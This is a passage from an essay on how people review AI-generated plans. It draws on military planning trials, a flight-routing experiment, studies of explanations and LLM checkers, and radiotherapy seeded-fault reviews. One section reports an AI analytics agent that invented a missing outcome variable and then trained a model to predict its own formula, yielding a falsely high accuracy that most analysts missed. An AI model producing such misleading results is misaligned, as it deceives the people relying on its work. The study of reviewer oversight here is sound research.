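If reviewers spent as long on each plan as the staff take to produce one, the Air Force would need 533 reviewers per vendor to keep up with the software. At ten seconds per plan, it would need only 17, but they would be unlikely to notice an unsuitable sensor in that time.

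The software produced about 300 alternatives for each of the 20 problems, but the commander needs only one that works for each, so the 6,000 plans don't all need approval. Henley says that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, if the faults were spread at random, a reviewer who made no mistakes and took the plans one at a time would examine about 29 to find a valid plan for every problem. At 5 minutes 20 seconds each, that would take about two and a half hours.

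Real reviewers miss some faulty plans. If they caught 63% of them, the detection rate from radiotherapy, and rejected no sound plans, about one approved plan in seven would still be faulty, or nearly three of the 20. If 90% of the recommendations were valid, fewer than one of the 20 would be faulty on average. Improving the planner therefore helps more here than adding alternatives.

Extra alternatives don't protect against a fault they all share. Henley reports that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, so one defect accounted for at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. If a tool ignores the weather, all 300 of its answers to a problem may fail for the same reason, and ranking them by score would not help unless the scoring took the weather into account. But a reviewer who recognises the defect in the third plan can ask the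 developers to fix it without looking for it in the other 5,997.

DASH-3, in September 2025, produced a much larger gap between people and software. Military staff from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on courses of action, or sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent, for problems such as long-range attacks and moving aircraft to other bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The AI systems generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

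The circumstances favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took the staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyberspace and the sea. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The staff worked with unclassified approximations instead of their usual classified data on real weapons and sensors. They also had about 20 pages of briefing documents, which they often forgot or misremembered under pressure.

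The AI tools received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% result had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. That is a legitimate way to build a planning tool, but the result depended on a good deal of human preparation, and there might not be time for that in a sudden crisis.

The 97% is also for the best tool only. Henley does not report the share for the others or the number of plans behind either percentage, so the 97% could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. The simulation could not fully include the effects of weather, so the organisers added them by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-3 may therefore have been a weak test for the kind of subtle weather error that the general had described after DASH-2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready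 for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Can a weaker planner check a stronger one?

Even so, AI planners may well outperform their reviewers in many fields. A person whose own plans fail half the time will often disagree with a tool whose plans nearly always work, and the tool will usually be right when they disagree, which can make the review seem useless.

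Expert review can increase or reduce the number of faulty plans, depending on what replaces the rejected ones. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 plans, of which 30 (3%, as in DASH-3) are faulty. A reviewer catches 63% of the faulty plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, for a total of about 67 rejections. If the reviewer writes the replacements, and 52% of those are faulty, about 46 of the 1,000 final plans will be faulty, about 50% more than without review. If the tool writes the replacements instead, and 3% of those are faulty, the total will be about 13.

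More generally, with *p* and *d* as before, let *f* be the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *q* the share of replacement plans that are faulty. Review lowers the number of faulty plans when

*f* < *pd*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 3% and *d* = 63%, the limits are as follows.

| Who supplies the replacement | Faulty replacements | Highest tolerable share of sound plans rejected |
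|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, planning as in DASH-3 | 52% | 1.8% |
| A better human planner | 10% | 17.5% |
| The same AI tool | 3% | 63% |

In the last row, *q* equals *p* and the condition reduces to *f* < *d*. The reviewer only has to reject faulty plans at a higher rate than sound ones, and may be a far worse planner than the tool. This assumes that a new draft does not repeat the old fault. If the tool always ignores the weather, someone has to supply that information or fix the tool. The formula also leaves out the time lost to unnecessary rejections, which in an emergency could matter more than the faults.

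Being a weak planner is therefore a good reason not to let someone rewrite a strong planner's work, but it is not enough reason to deny them the power to reject it. Whether they should have that power depends on whether they can tell faulty plans from sound ones, which DASH-3 did not measure.

People can probably check many plans that they would struggle to make themselves. Finding a route for an aircraft means searching through many combinations of fuel, timing and threats, but checking whether the aircraft has enough fuel for a proposed route is a short calculation. A reviewer also needs to find only one broken requirement to reject a plan. The staff in DASH-3 struggled partly because they could not keep 20 pages of new information in mind under pressure. A reviewer with the pages open can look up the range of a missile, so the staff's poor planning is only weak evidence that people would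 check plans poorly.

Approving a plan is harder than rejecting one, however, because the plan has to meet every requirement, including any that nobody wrote down. Some reviewers also find checking harder than doing the work. Baolin and Harvey quote a Google engineer who called reviewing another person's code "so much harder than writing it". A reviewer may have to reconstruct why the author chose each step, and may struggle to follow the reasoning of a better planner. These are engineers' impressions from 2025, not measured detection rates, but they are a good reason not to assume that checking is easy.

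A reviewer may also have information that the AI lacks, which is a separate advantage from planning skill. The engineers who corrected the Mars route had images that the AI probably lacked. An officer may know that a tanker aircraft is under repair, and an Amazon engineer may know that a wiki page is years out of date. Baolin and Harvey advise organisations to connect AI tools to their internal code and documentation. This should prevent many errors caused by missing information, but it also gives the tools access to the outdated pages, so a reviewer with current knowledge would still be useful even if the AI were a much better planner.

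A direct test would give the DASH-3 staff a mix of sound and faulty AI plans, along with the documents and a realistic time limit, and record *d* and *f*. Their review would be worth having if *d* were clearly higher than *f*, regardless of how well they plan, but would add only delay if the two rates were about equal.

Some plans are too broad for any one person to check. A plan that combines air operations, electronic warfare and cyberspace may need a specialist for each part. The financial firms in the FCA's review likewise stressed having a range of experts examine major changes. Someone must still check how the parts interact, since a jamming plan and a flight plan can each be sound and still interfere with each other. If nobody can do that in the time available, the organisation can ask the AI system for a simpler plan that someone can check, even if it looks less effective.

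## Presenting the plan so that its faults can be seen

A qualified signer can approve a faulty plan despite knowing enough to recognise the fault. In an experiment in the early 1990s, four airline pilots accepted a route their planning software suggested, and shortly afterwards judged it very poor.

### The route between two storms

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, funded the experiment. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested a tool for changing a flight's route when bad weather lies ahead. Thirty commercial pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of flying experience, each used one of three versions:

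- Pilots with the sketching version drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the time, fuel and best altitudes.
- Pilots with the on-request version could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- Pilots with the automatic version had all these functions, but also saw a computer-generated route as soon as the case began.

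The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The three versions gave access to the same weather data but differed in who proposed a route and when.

The third of the four cases was a trap. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced widespread thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The automatic version immediately suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells. The forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation on that route, so it met the strictest limit the software could apply. But the software treated the forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could easily have grown together and closed the gap. The researchers considered a western route clearly better, but the software proposed it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation.

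| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Four times as many pilots accepted the poor route with the automatic version as with the sketching version. But with groups this small, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. The middle figure, three of ten, is also uncertain. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report written when 27 pilots had taken part, gave it as none of nine. One more pilot cannot explain that change, so the researchers presumably reclassified some routes. Both reports count four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the poor route.

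Layton, Mccoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on the results from both pilots and dispatchers and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The results from both groups support this effect better than the pilots' results alone. The problem is current again because some dispatchers now use AI software that, as Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*, searches weather and congestion data faster than a person can.

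Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out the western route but rejected it solely because the forecast included moderate turbulence towards the end. They then went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if its forecast was wrong. Smith and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" on the computer a shallow label. A reminder to consider other routes would probably have achieved little, because these pilots had already done so.

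The first case suggests a better explanation. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose their next waypoint at a point north of a storm. To choose, they looked closely at the map, noticed how near one option came to the storm, and wondered whether the storm might move. Six of the ten stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Most of the pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map and concluded that it was fine. This did no harm, because the computer's route was reasonable. In the third case, looking at the plan in the same way hid its worst fault.

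Drawing the route did not guarantee a good one either. One pilot in the sketching group reached the poor eastern route without any suggestion, by choosing one waypoint at a time and never comparing whole routes. Another flew so far around the storms that the route used 24% more fuel than the western one.

In the second case, the computer's suggestions clearly helped. Routes north and south of a storm were about equally long, but the northern routes had tailwinds and the southern routes had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, compared with one in the on-request group and none in the automatic group. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots in the sketching group had not opened the wind map.

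Removing the suggestions would therefore have made ordinary flights slightly worse while reducing bad choices in a rare, dangerous case. Keeping the suggestions but presenting them differently would be better. That involves deciding what the signer does before seeing the plan, which alternatives appear beside it, and how the plan shows its assumptions and sources.

### Forming a view before seeing the plan

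If an early suggestion shapes how people see a problem, an obvious remedy is to have the signer think it through before seeing the AI's plan. The flight-planning experiment did not test this directly. The sketching group never saw a computer route, and the automatic group saw one before doing anything else. The on-request group came closest, since they could study the weather before asking for a route. But nothing required them to settle on a view first, and three of them still chose the eastern route.

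*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's. In one of its experiments, participants answered reasoning problems and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer. Across 206 trials in which the two answers differed, participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest, but only 36% of the time when it was highest. Confidence was still linked to keeping one's answer after the researchers controlled for who was right.

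Commitment thus helps signers hold to their own judgement against a bad plan, but it may also make them hold to it when they are mistaken and the plan is good. The second effect matters more as AI planners improve. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) cites research in which measures that force people to think for themselves reduced overreliance without making them better at telling when to rely on the AI. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Li and colleagues, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

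Before seeing the plan, it should be enough for the signer to read the task and the main data, then write down the worst hazards, the conditions any plan must meet, and what would justify a refusal. The signer probably should not draft a complete rival plan, because that takes a long time and someone who has just spent an hour on their own route may be reluctant to give it up. In the third flight case, a pilot might have written that the storms could merge and that no route should depend on a gap between them. The eastern route would then have failed a test the pilot had set before seeing it. This advice is an inference from the experiments and would be worth testing with real signers.

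### Alternatives, assumptions and sources

Smith and colleagues suggest having the computer produce the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the user has to look at the data to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warn that people may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. Skywise (2026) advertises a similar commercial flight-planning tool, which fully computes several routes and compares them by attributes such as fuel burn and distance.

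The debriefings provide weak evidence in favour of comparison. The researchers asked each pilot to assess the full range of routes, including ones the pilot had not explored. During this assessment, the four pilots in the automatic group called their choice very poor, so they evidently knew enough to see the problem. However, the questions may have led them to suspect that something was wrong, and they had also had more time to think.

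A comparison table also needs columns that show each option's weaknesses. If the table had covered only fuel, distance and forecast turbulence, the eastern route could have looked better than the western one. Its weakness would have appeared only in a column showing what happens to each route if the storms don't move as forecast.

A general confidence score would not necessarily have helped. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, whereas showing detailed reasoning changed their reliance very little. But a score is useful only if it accounts for the relevant uncertainty. The flight software did not account for forecast errors, so any confidence score it calculated from the same model would presumably have been high for the eastern route.

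A plan is more informative if it states the assumption it relies on and how wrong that assumption can be before the plan fails. For example, a pilot can question the assumption that "the storms will stay apart." If the plan also states how much the gap could narrow before the route became unsafe, the pilot can see how much depends on that assumption. Smith and colleagues also propose that the software warn users when a route comes too close to a developing problem, or not suggest the route at all.

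Stating the source of each piece of information and the time it refers to prevents simple mix-ups. In the third case, some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used current weather, apparently without realising which map was on the screen. The display labelled the maps, but not prominently enough. The pilots who missed the headwinds in the second case could have found them on another map, which is why a fact that could change the decision belongs next to the step it affects.

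A tidy layout can hide a plan's weaknesses. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the requirements. Participants judged fairly well how far to trust the good plans, but not the poor ones. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one participant wrote. Another complained that the plans were far too detailed. One plan combined two actions in a single step, and when nobody could edit it, the agent left out one of the transactions. Such an omission is easier to spot when each action has its own step.

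### Whether explanations help

AI systems can easily write a justification for each step of a plan, and reviewers tend to like having one. But a justification may only make the plan more convincing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

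Readers can estimate from the study's accuracy and acceptance figures how many wrong answers each group caught and how many correct ones it rejected.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| An AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant. But the explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, which overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Using explanations to save time could make sense for low-stakes answers, where a needless rejection is about as bad as a missed error, but not for plans that could do serious harm.

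The test put explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers had instructed the AI to justify the answer, and the participants who saw its explanation could not consult the article. The AI did sometimes point out that the answer was wrong. A radiotherapy physicist with access to the scans would probably do better than a member of the public with only an explanation, but might also check fewer scans after reading a fluent explanation.

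Retrieved passages worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people who had the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the group that had passages was not significant. Plans mostly resemble the lists and summaries, so a signer needs both the extracts that support each step and links to the full sources, since the extracts may omit evidence against the plan.

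Some explanations are easier to check than others. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people verified an AI's reasoning faster and more accurately with interactive layouts than with ordinary text. *Justified or Just Convincing* cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom make a person and an AI better together than either alone, because they do not help the person verify the answer. For the eastern route, telling a reviewer "this is the safest option" is of no use, whereas "the forecast shows a gap here when the aircraft arrives" directs them to the specific map that shows the weakness.

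### Automated checks before the review

Software can remove many faults before a person sees the plan. A simulation, like JPL's for the rover routes, can reveal only problems that its model includes. Rule checks compare the plan with exact requirements, such as a minimum amount of fuel on arrival. They take little effort to run and are consistent, but they catch only faults that someone has written a rule for. The flight software warned pilots if a route would use up all the fuel, but it had no rule about narrow gaps between storms.

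Language models can look for faults that nobody has written a rule to catch. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models examine sequences of actions for household tasks, such as making a sandwich. People had recorded these sequences, so the faults were human ones. The researchers measured recall, the share of faulty steps that a model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged steps that were faulty.

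| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the figures still show the trade-off between raising fewer false alarms and missing fewer faults. If a person reviews the flagged steps anyway, false alarms take only some of their time, so missing fewer faults is usually more valuable.

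Recall for steps differs from the detection rate for plans. Suppose a plan has three faulty steps and the checker has an 80% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The checker will almost certainly find at least one and send the plan back, but will find all three only 51% of the time, so the revised plan may well still contain one of the original faults.

Hariharan and colleagues also had a second model revise the sequence after each critique, until the checker flagged no more faults or five rounds had passed. Gemini 2.5's recall rose from 74% to between 84% and 89%, depending on which model made the revisions. DeepSeek-R1's stayed between 62% and 68%. The checker stopped flagging faults in nearly all the sequences within three rounds, but this doesn't show that they were free of faults. With DeepSeek-R1, about a third of the faults could still be there.

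The models often missed inefficiencies spread over a long sequence, such as picking up an object early and using it much later. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) could have a similar weakness. It translates a robot's task into formal logic, then has a language model examine each action alongside its neighbours, typically up to five on either side. In the paper's tea-making example, the system finds a missing tea bag and an unnecessary second pouring. But the formula requires only that the robot heat the water, add the tea and serve it at some point, in any order. A plan that served the tea first would satisfy it, so the language model has to catch mistakes in the order. With five neighbours on either side, the model would never examine two conflicting steps together if they were twenty steps apart.

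A different model may be a better critic of an AI-written plan than the model that wrote it. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using different models. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one.

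Two models can also miss the same faults. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A critic from another company is still worth trying, but like a second signer, it may catch fewer additional faults than its own detection rate would lead you to expect.

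The critic's instructions also matter. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026), two models with an ordinary review prompt found 12% of 145 known errors in the texts they reviewed, and neither found any of the errors in which the text reversed a trend. When the prompt told them to verify the contents, they found 22% of the errors. A list of things to verify is therefore much better than a general request to review the plan.

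A separate model can also check the explanations before the signer reads them. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), the best pair of models blocked 164 of 209 faulty explanations, which left 45 for users to detect.

### How a clean check can lower the reviewer's guard

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the instructions told the group that received explanations that "a different AI" would check each answer. These participants placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers than the other groups did, though they trusted the check no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. They accepted 86.5% of the AI's answers when only about 70% were correct. A signer who sees a row of green ticks above a plan may well react the same way.

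The check can still be worth having. Suppose it catches some of the faulty plans, but its clean result on the rest lowers the reviewer's detection rate from 74% to 40%, as between the first and last groups in the experiment. The check must then catch more than about 57% of the faulty plans for the two together to miss fewer than the reviewer would alone. A check that catches 80% would leave 12% of the faulty plans undetected, compared with 26% for the reviewer alone. One that catches 22%, like the fixed rules in the household study, would leave 47%. The real threshold is probably higher, because the faults a machine misses are often the harder ones to find.

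The total also does not show how the check changes the mix of faults that remain. If the check cannot detect a certain kind of fault, only the reviewer can catch it, and in this example the reviewer would then miss 60% of such faults instead of 26%. An automated check could therefore halve the total number of faulty plans that pass while more than doubling the number with faults it cannot detect. In the flight case, a second check based on the same forecast would have approved the eastern route again.

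The signer should know what each check covered and what it could not have found. "No turbulence on the forecast route; effect of forecast errors not tested" gives the signer more reason to look closely than a green tick does. It may also help to show any failures immediately but withhold clean results until the signer has had a first look at the plan. If earlier checks found several serious faults in the draft, the signer should see that history too, because the plan may still contain others.

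### A specification for a reviewable plan

The specification below should fit on a page, with links to the full steps and data. The last column applies it to the eastern route. The signer sees the first row and the underlying data, fills in the second row, and only then opens the rest.

| Part | What it contains | Example: the eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The goal, the conditions any plan must meet, and the harm if it fails | Reach San Antonio with enough fuel to divert, and keep clear of severe storms |
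| Signer's first view | The main hazards and the grounds for refusal, written before seeing the plan | The storms may merge; refuse a route that depends on a gap between them |
| Steps | One action per step, with exact settings and the expected result | Each waypoint, with altitude, arrival time and remaining fuel |
| Reasons and sources | The evidence for each important step, its date and time, a link to the full source, and any relevant data the planner lacked | Current radar for the first part of the flight, forecast radar for the rest |
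| Assumptions | What must be true for the plan to work, and how wrong it can be before the plan fails | The storm cells stay apart until the aircraft has passed; the narrowest safe gap |
| Alternatives | The best plan of each different kind, judged by the same criteria, including what happens if a main assumption is wrong | A route west of the storms, with moderate turbulence forecast near the end |
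| Checks | Each check, its result, the version of the plan it covered, and the faults it cannot find | No turbulence or precipitation forecast; effect of forecast errors not tested |
| Last chance to change | The point after which the plan is hard to reverse, and what to look for before then | The last waypoint before the gap; leave the route if the storms are closing in |
| Decision | The signer's name, the exact version approved or refused, the reasons, and the risks accepted | Refused: the route depends on the gap staying open |

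## Checking the plan: what reviewers catch, miss and spoil

Even a well-presented plan needs a reviewer who finds its faults. Some of the most direct evidence of how often experts find them comes from radiotherapy, where researchers have put known errors, called *seeded faults*, into automatically generated plans and asked hospital staff to review the plans.

A radiotherapy plan sets the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams that a machine will aim at a tumour. Staff first outline the target and the nearby organs on a CT scan, a step called contouring, and add a margin in case the target is not exactly where the scan shows it. They then search for beam settings that give the target its prescribed dose and spare the organs. Software can now do both the contouring and the search. A radiation oncologist prescribes the dose and approves the plan, a medical physicist checks it, and radiation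 therapists take the scan and deliver the treatment. The cancer may survive if the dose is too low or misses part of the target, and a dose that is too high or lands in the wrong place harms healthy tissue. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites research in which poor planning substantially raised the risk of such harm.

Three studies have tested how well people review the output of the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), which researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston are developing for clinics with few resources. Its developers ran all three studies, although they published several results that reflect badly on it.

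### A good plan for the wrong target

RPA users enter the dose, the areas to treat and the margins on a request form, and the software does the rest. Court and colleagues wanted to know whether a physicist's review would catch a mistake on that form. They generated plans for 20 prostate patients, ten of them deliberately difficult cases so that reviewers would have other things to find. Five plans had seeded faults:

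- One had a dose of 66 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of the clinic's standard 60.
- Three had a margin of 3 mm on all sides. The standard for the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.
- One had both faults.

Five physicists from one institution, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans in their treatment planning software. They had the clinic's written standard for doses and margins, but not the request forms or the user guide. The researchers withheld these because they expected many reviewers in ordinary clinics would not read them.

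Four of the five physicists caught the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three caught the one in the second ten. Nobody flagged a correct dose. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 80%, but these counts suggest 70%. Both figures are higher than the 63% and 67% that Ford and Gopan found for physicists' reviews of ordinary plans.

The results for margins were much worse. The paper reports false alarms as percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

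| Physicist | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

D and E did not comment on margins. The other three caught every wrong margin, but C objected to 18 of the 20 plans. Someone who picked 18 plans at random would include all four faulty ones about 63% of the time. A objected to ten plans, and a random pick of ten would include all four faulty ones only about 4% of the time, so A could probably tell wrong margins from right ones to some extent. On average, the five physicists caught 60% of the wrong margins and flagged 39% of the correct ones. A clinic that followed up all 43 objections would find 31 false alarms.

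Margins are difficult to check because they surround an irregular three-dimensional shape. Two physicists measured them by hand, and one redrew them in the planning software. But two programs can draw the same margin slightly differently, and Court and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect them to agree to within a millimetre. The seeded error was only one millimetre at the back of the prostate but three on the other sides, so measurements on those sides should have been more informative.

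The researchers tried two ways to make the error easier to see. In the second ten plans, they included in each target's name whether its margin was standard, so the plans with wrong margins had "NonStandardMargin" in a target's name. This made no difference, possibly because the physicists did not expect to find margins in a name. The researchers then added a reference outline to the first ten plans and asked for another review, but the false alarms continued. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started to flag them, but by then knew they were an issue.

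The study used only five faulty plans, all for prostate cancer, and did not test the reviews by oncologists and therapists. A larger study could change the percentages considerably, but a clinic can hardly depend on a check that two out of five physicists did not make.

### What the plan alone cannot show

The plans with wrong margins met their dose goals because the software measured the dose within a target it had drawn with the wrong margin. A reviewer who looked only at a plan's own results would have seen nothing wrong. When Court and colleagues measured the dose within the correct target, the dose that at least 98% of the prostate target received fell from a median of 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

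The physicists could compare each plan with a standard that applied to every patient, but many settings legitimately differ between patients. For example, RPA users choose whether to treat the pelvic lymph nodes. If a user forgot to select them, the plan would look sound for someone whose nodes needed no treatment. A mistyped dose or margin is equally hard to recognise where doctors may deliberately depart from the standard. Reviewers can catch such mistakes only if they know what the doctor wanted, however carefully they read the plan.

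The reviewer also needs the doctor's own prescription, from before anyone entered it into the planning software. The request form would probably have helped the physicists, who could have read "3 mm" there instead of measuring it and then compared it with the clinic's standard. But the mistake was already on the form, so someone who checked only whether the plan matched the form would have approved every faulty plan.

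### Similar blind spots with a newer model

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that data analysts can make a similar mistake. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants worked with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left.

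Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing record from other columns and then train the model to predict it from those same columns. The model appeared to be about 90% accurate or better, but it had only learned the agent's own formula. Like the radiotherapy plans, it passed a test that contained the original mistake. Of the 15 participants who submitted a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw and didn't notice it. The researchers had classed four of those 11 as experts.

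These participants had steered the agent themselves under time pressure, so they were closer to authors than to independent reviewers. In a separate task, they worked without AI help to edit a plan for studying which employees use an AI assistant. The researchers had planted five faults in the plan and told the participants that an AI agent had written it.

| Fault in the plan | Participants who caught it (of 20) |
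|---|---|
| It left out everyone who had not used the assistant | 12 |
| It compared departments but not levels of seniority | 10 |
| It relied on a single measure of use | 9 |
| It treated an arbitrary cut-off as a conclusion | 4 |
| It proposed an unsuitable chart for managers | 4 |

The average detection rate was 39%. The participants also reviewed a finished analysis with three more faults, which they could find only by comparing the text with the code or results. Three people caught one of these faults, and nobody caught the other two. In one, the text left out that the correlations were too close to zero to show a relationship.

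Only eight of the 20 participants counted as experts in data science, so 39% is not a fair estimate of what a qualified signer would catch. The participants had only half an hour for both reviews, and some of the faults, such as the choice of chart, are partly matters of taste. Every plan in the study was flawed, so the study does not show how many false alarms these reviewers would raise. Still, they almost completely failed to compare claims with their evidence, which is a good reason to make that comparison a separate task.

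### What a checklist adds

A checklist is an easy way to make reviewers look at something they might otherwise skip. Nealon and colleagues built a 90-item checklist for RPA plans from professional guidance and an analysis of what could go wrong with the tool.

Eight experienced physicists each reviewed ten treatment plans in their usual way. Five of the plans had a planted fault, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body, a badly scaled dose, or radiation that did not cover the target properly. Two weeks later, they used a checklist to review ten new plans with similar faults. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. If 50 of every 1,000 plans at a clinic were faulty, the checklist would reduce the number of faulty plans that pass review from about 16 to about six.

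The physicists nevertheless disliked the checklist. In a survey afterwards, 80% said it was too long, and they complained that much of it repeated guidance they already followed. The researchers cut it to 18 items, removing most of the duplicates but keeping every check for failures particular to automated plans. Clinics are supposed to use the short list in addition to their normal review.

Fourteen trainee physicists then took part in a second, randomized study. The eight without a checklist caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with the short checklist caught 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically significant. Some trainees had also dropped out of the checklist group, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious. The evidence is therefore strongest for the long version, which reviewers are less likely to keep using.

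Even that evidence probably overstates the benefit. The physicists always used the checklist second, after practising on ten RPA plans. The seeded faults and many of the checklist items came from the same analysis of possible failures, so the list covered the kinds of error in the test. It might help much less with a fault that nobody had foreseen. Half the plans were faulty, far more than a reviewer would expect in a clinic.

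The results for individual faults suggest that a checklist can remind people to check something, but they still need to know how. Physicists caught a badly scaled dose 25% of the time without the list and 75% of the time with it, presumably because they knew how to check the dose but often didn't. Trainees found it much harder to judge whether the plan covered the right target. None caught that error without the list, and only 17% did with it, compared with all of the physicists who had the list.

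Reviewers said the checklist did not lengthen their reviews. Neither study reports how often reviewers objected to sound plans. This would be worth measuring, because the physicists who remembered to check margins in the later study raised many false alarms.

### Noticing an error and approving anyway

A reviewer who spots a fault still has to stop the plan. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested three points where the RPA waits for a person's approval. They told participants that the study was about how easy the system was to use, without mentioning possible errors. Participants shared their screens on a video call and voiced any concerns as they worked.

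Five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans, three of which contained planted errors. In one, the software had misplaced the point on which the treatment beams centre, which could send radiation to the wrong part of the body. Another had a wrong boundary for the treatment area, and the third cut off part of the patient. Four therapists responded correctly to all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but approved all the scans. The researchers attribute this to distractions in the therapist's surroundings.

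The paper gives the detection rate for this step as 83% in one place and 87% in another. Judging by their spoken comments, the therapists noticed all 15 errors, but the approvals described in the text let three through. The approval screen asked six yes-or-no questions about each scan, and a single "no" would have blocked that scan. So the distracted therapist must have answered "yes" to questions about faults they had just described.

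At another approval step, four trainee oncologists compared ten request forms, two of which contained errors, with the doctors' prescriptions. All four caught the wrong dose, but two missed an incorrect choice of lymph nodes. They said the choices were packed so tightly on the form that mistakes were easy to overlook. The researchers rearranged the form by left and right side, and five new trainees all caught both errors. The new layout may well be better, but if it made no difference, both misses would fall in the first group by chance about 17% of the time.

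The physicists' approval of contours went worst. A software bug spoiled the first session, so the researchers restarted the test with five patients. One patient's target outline had missing slices, and no physicist noticed. The physicists had to upload files and match organ names before approving, and mostly saw the approval as a way to move on to the next step. Several said contouring was not part of their job and they were uncomfortable questioning the doctors' judgement. The physicists also found the contour report overwhelmingly long.

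The researchers decided that this approval should not count as a check of the contours, and that oncologists must review the contours before the final approval. Before the test, a clinic could have counted the approval as one of three human safeguards. The percentages are very rough because all three results come from four or five people per group and a handful of chosen errors, but they still show that an approval step can fail completely, and why.

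### When editing makes a plan worse

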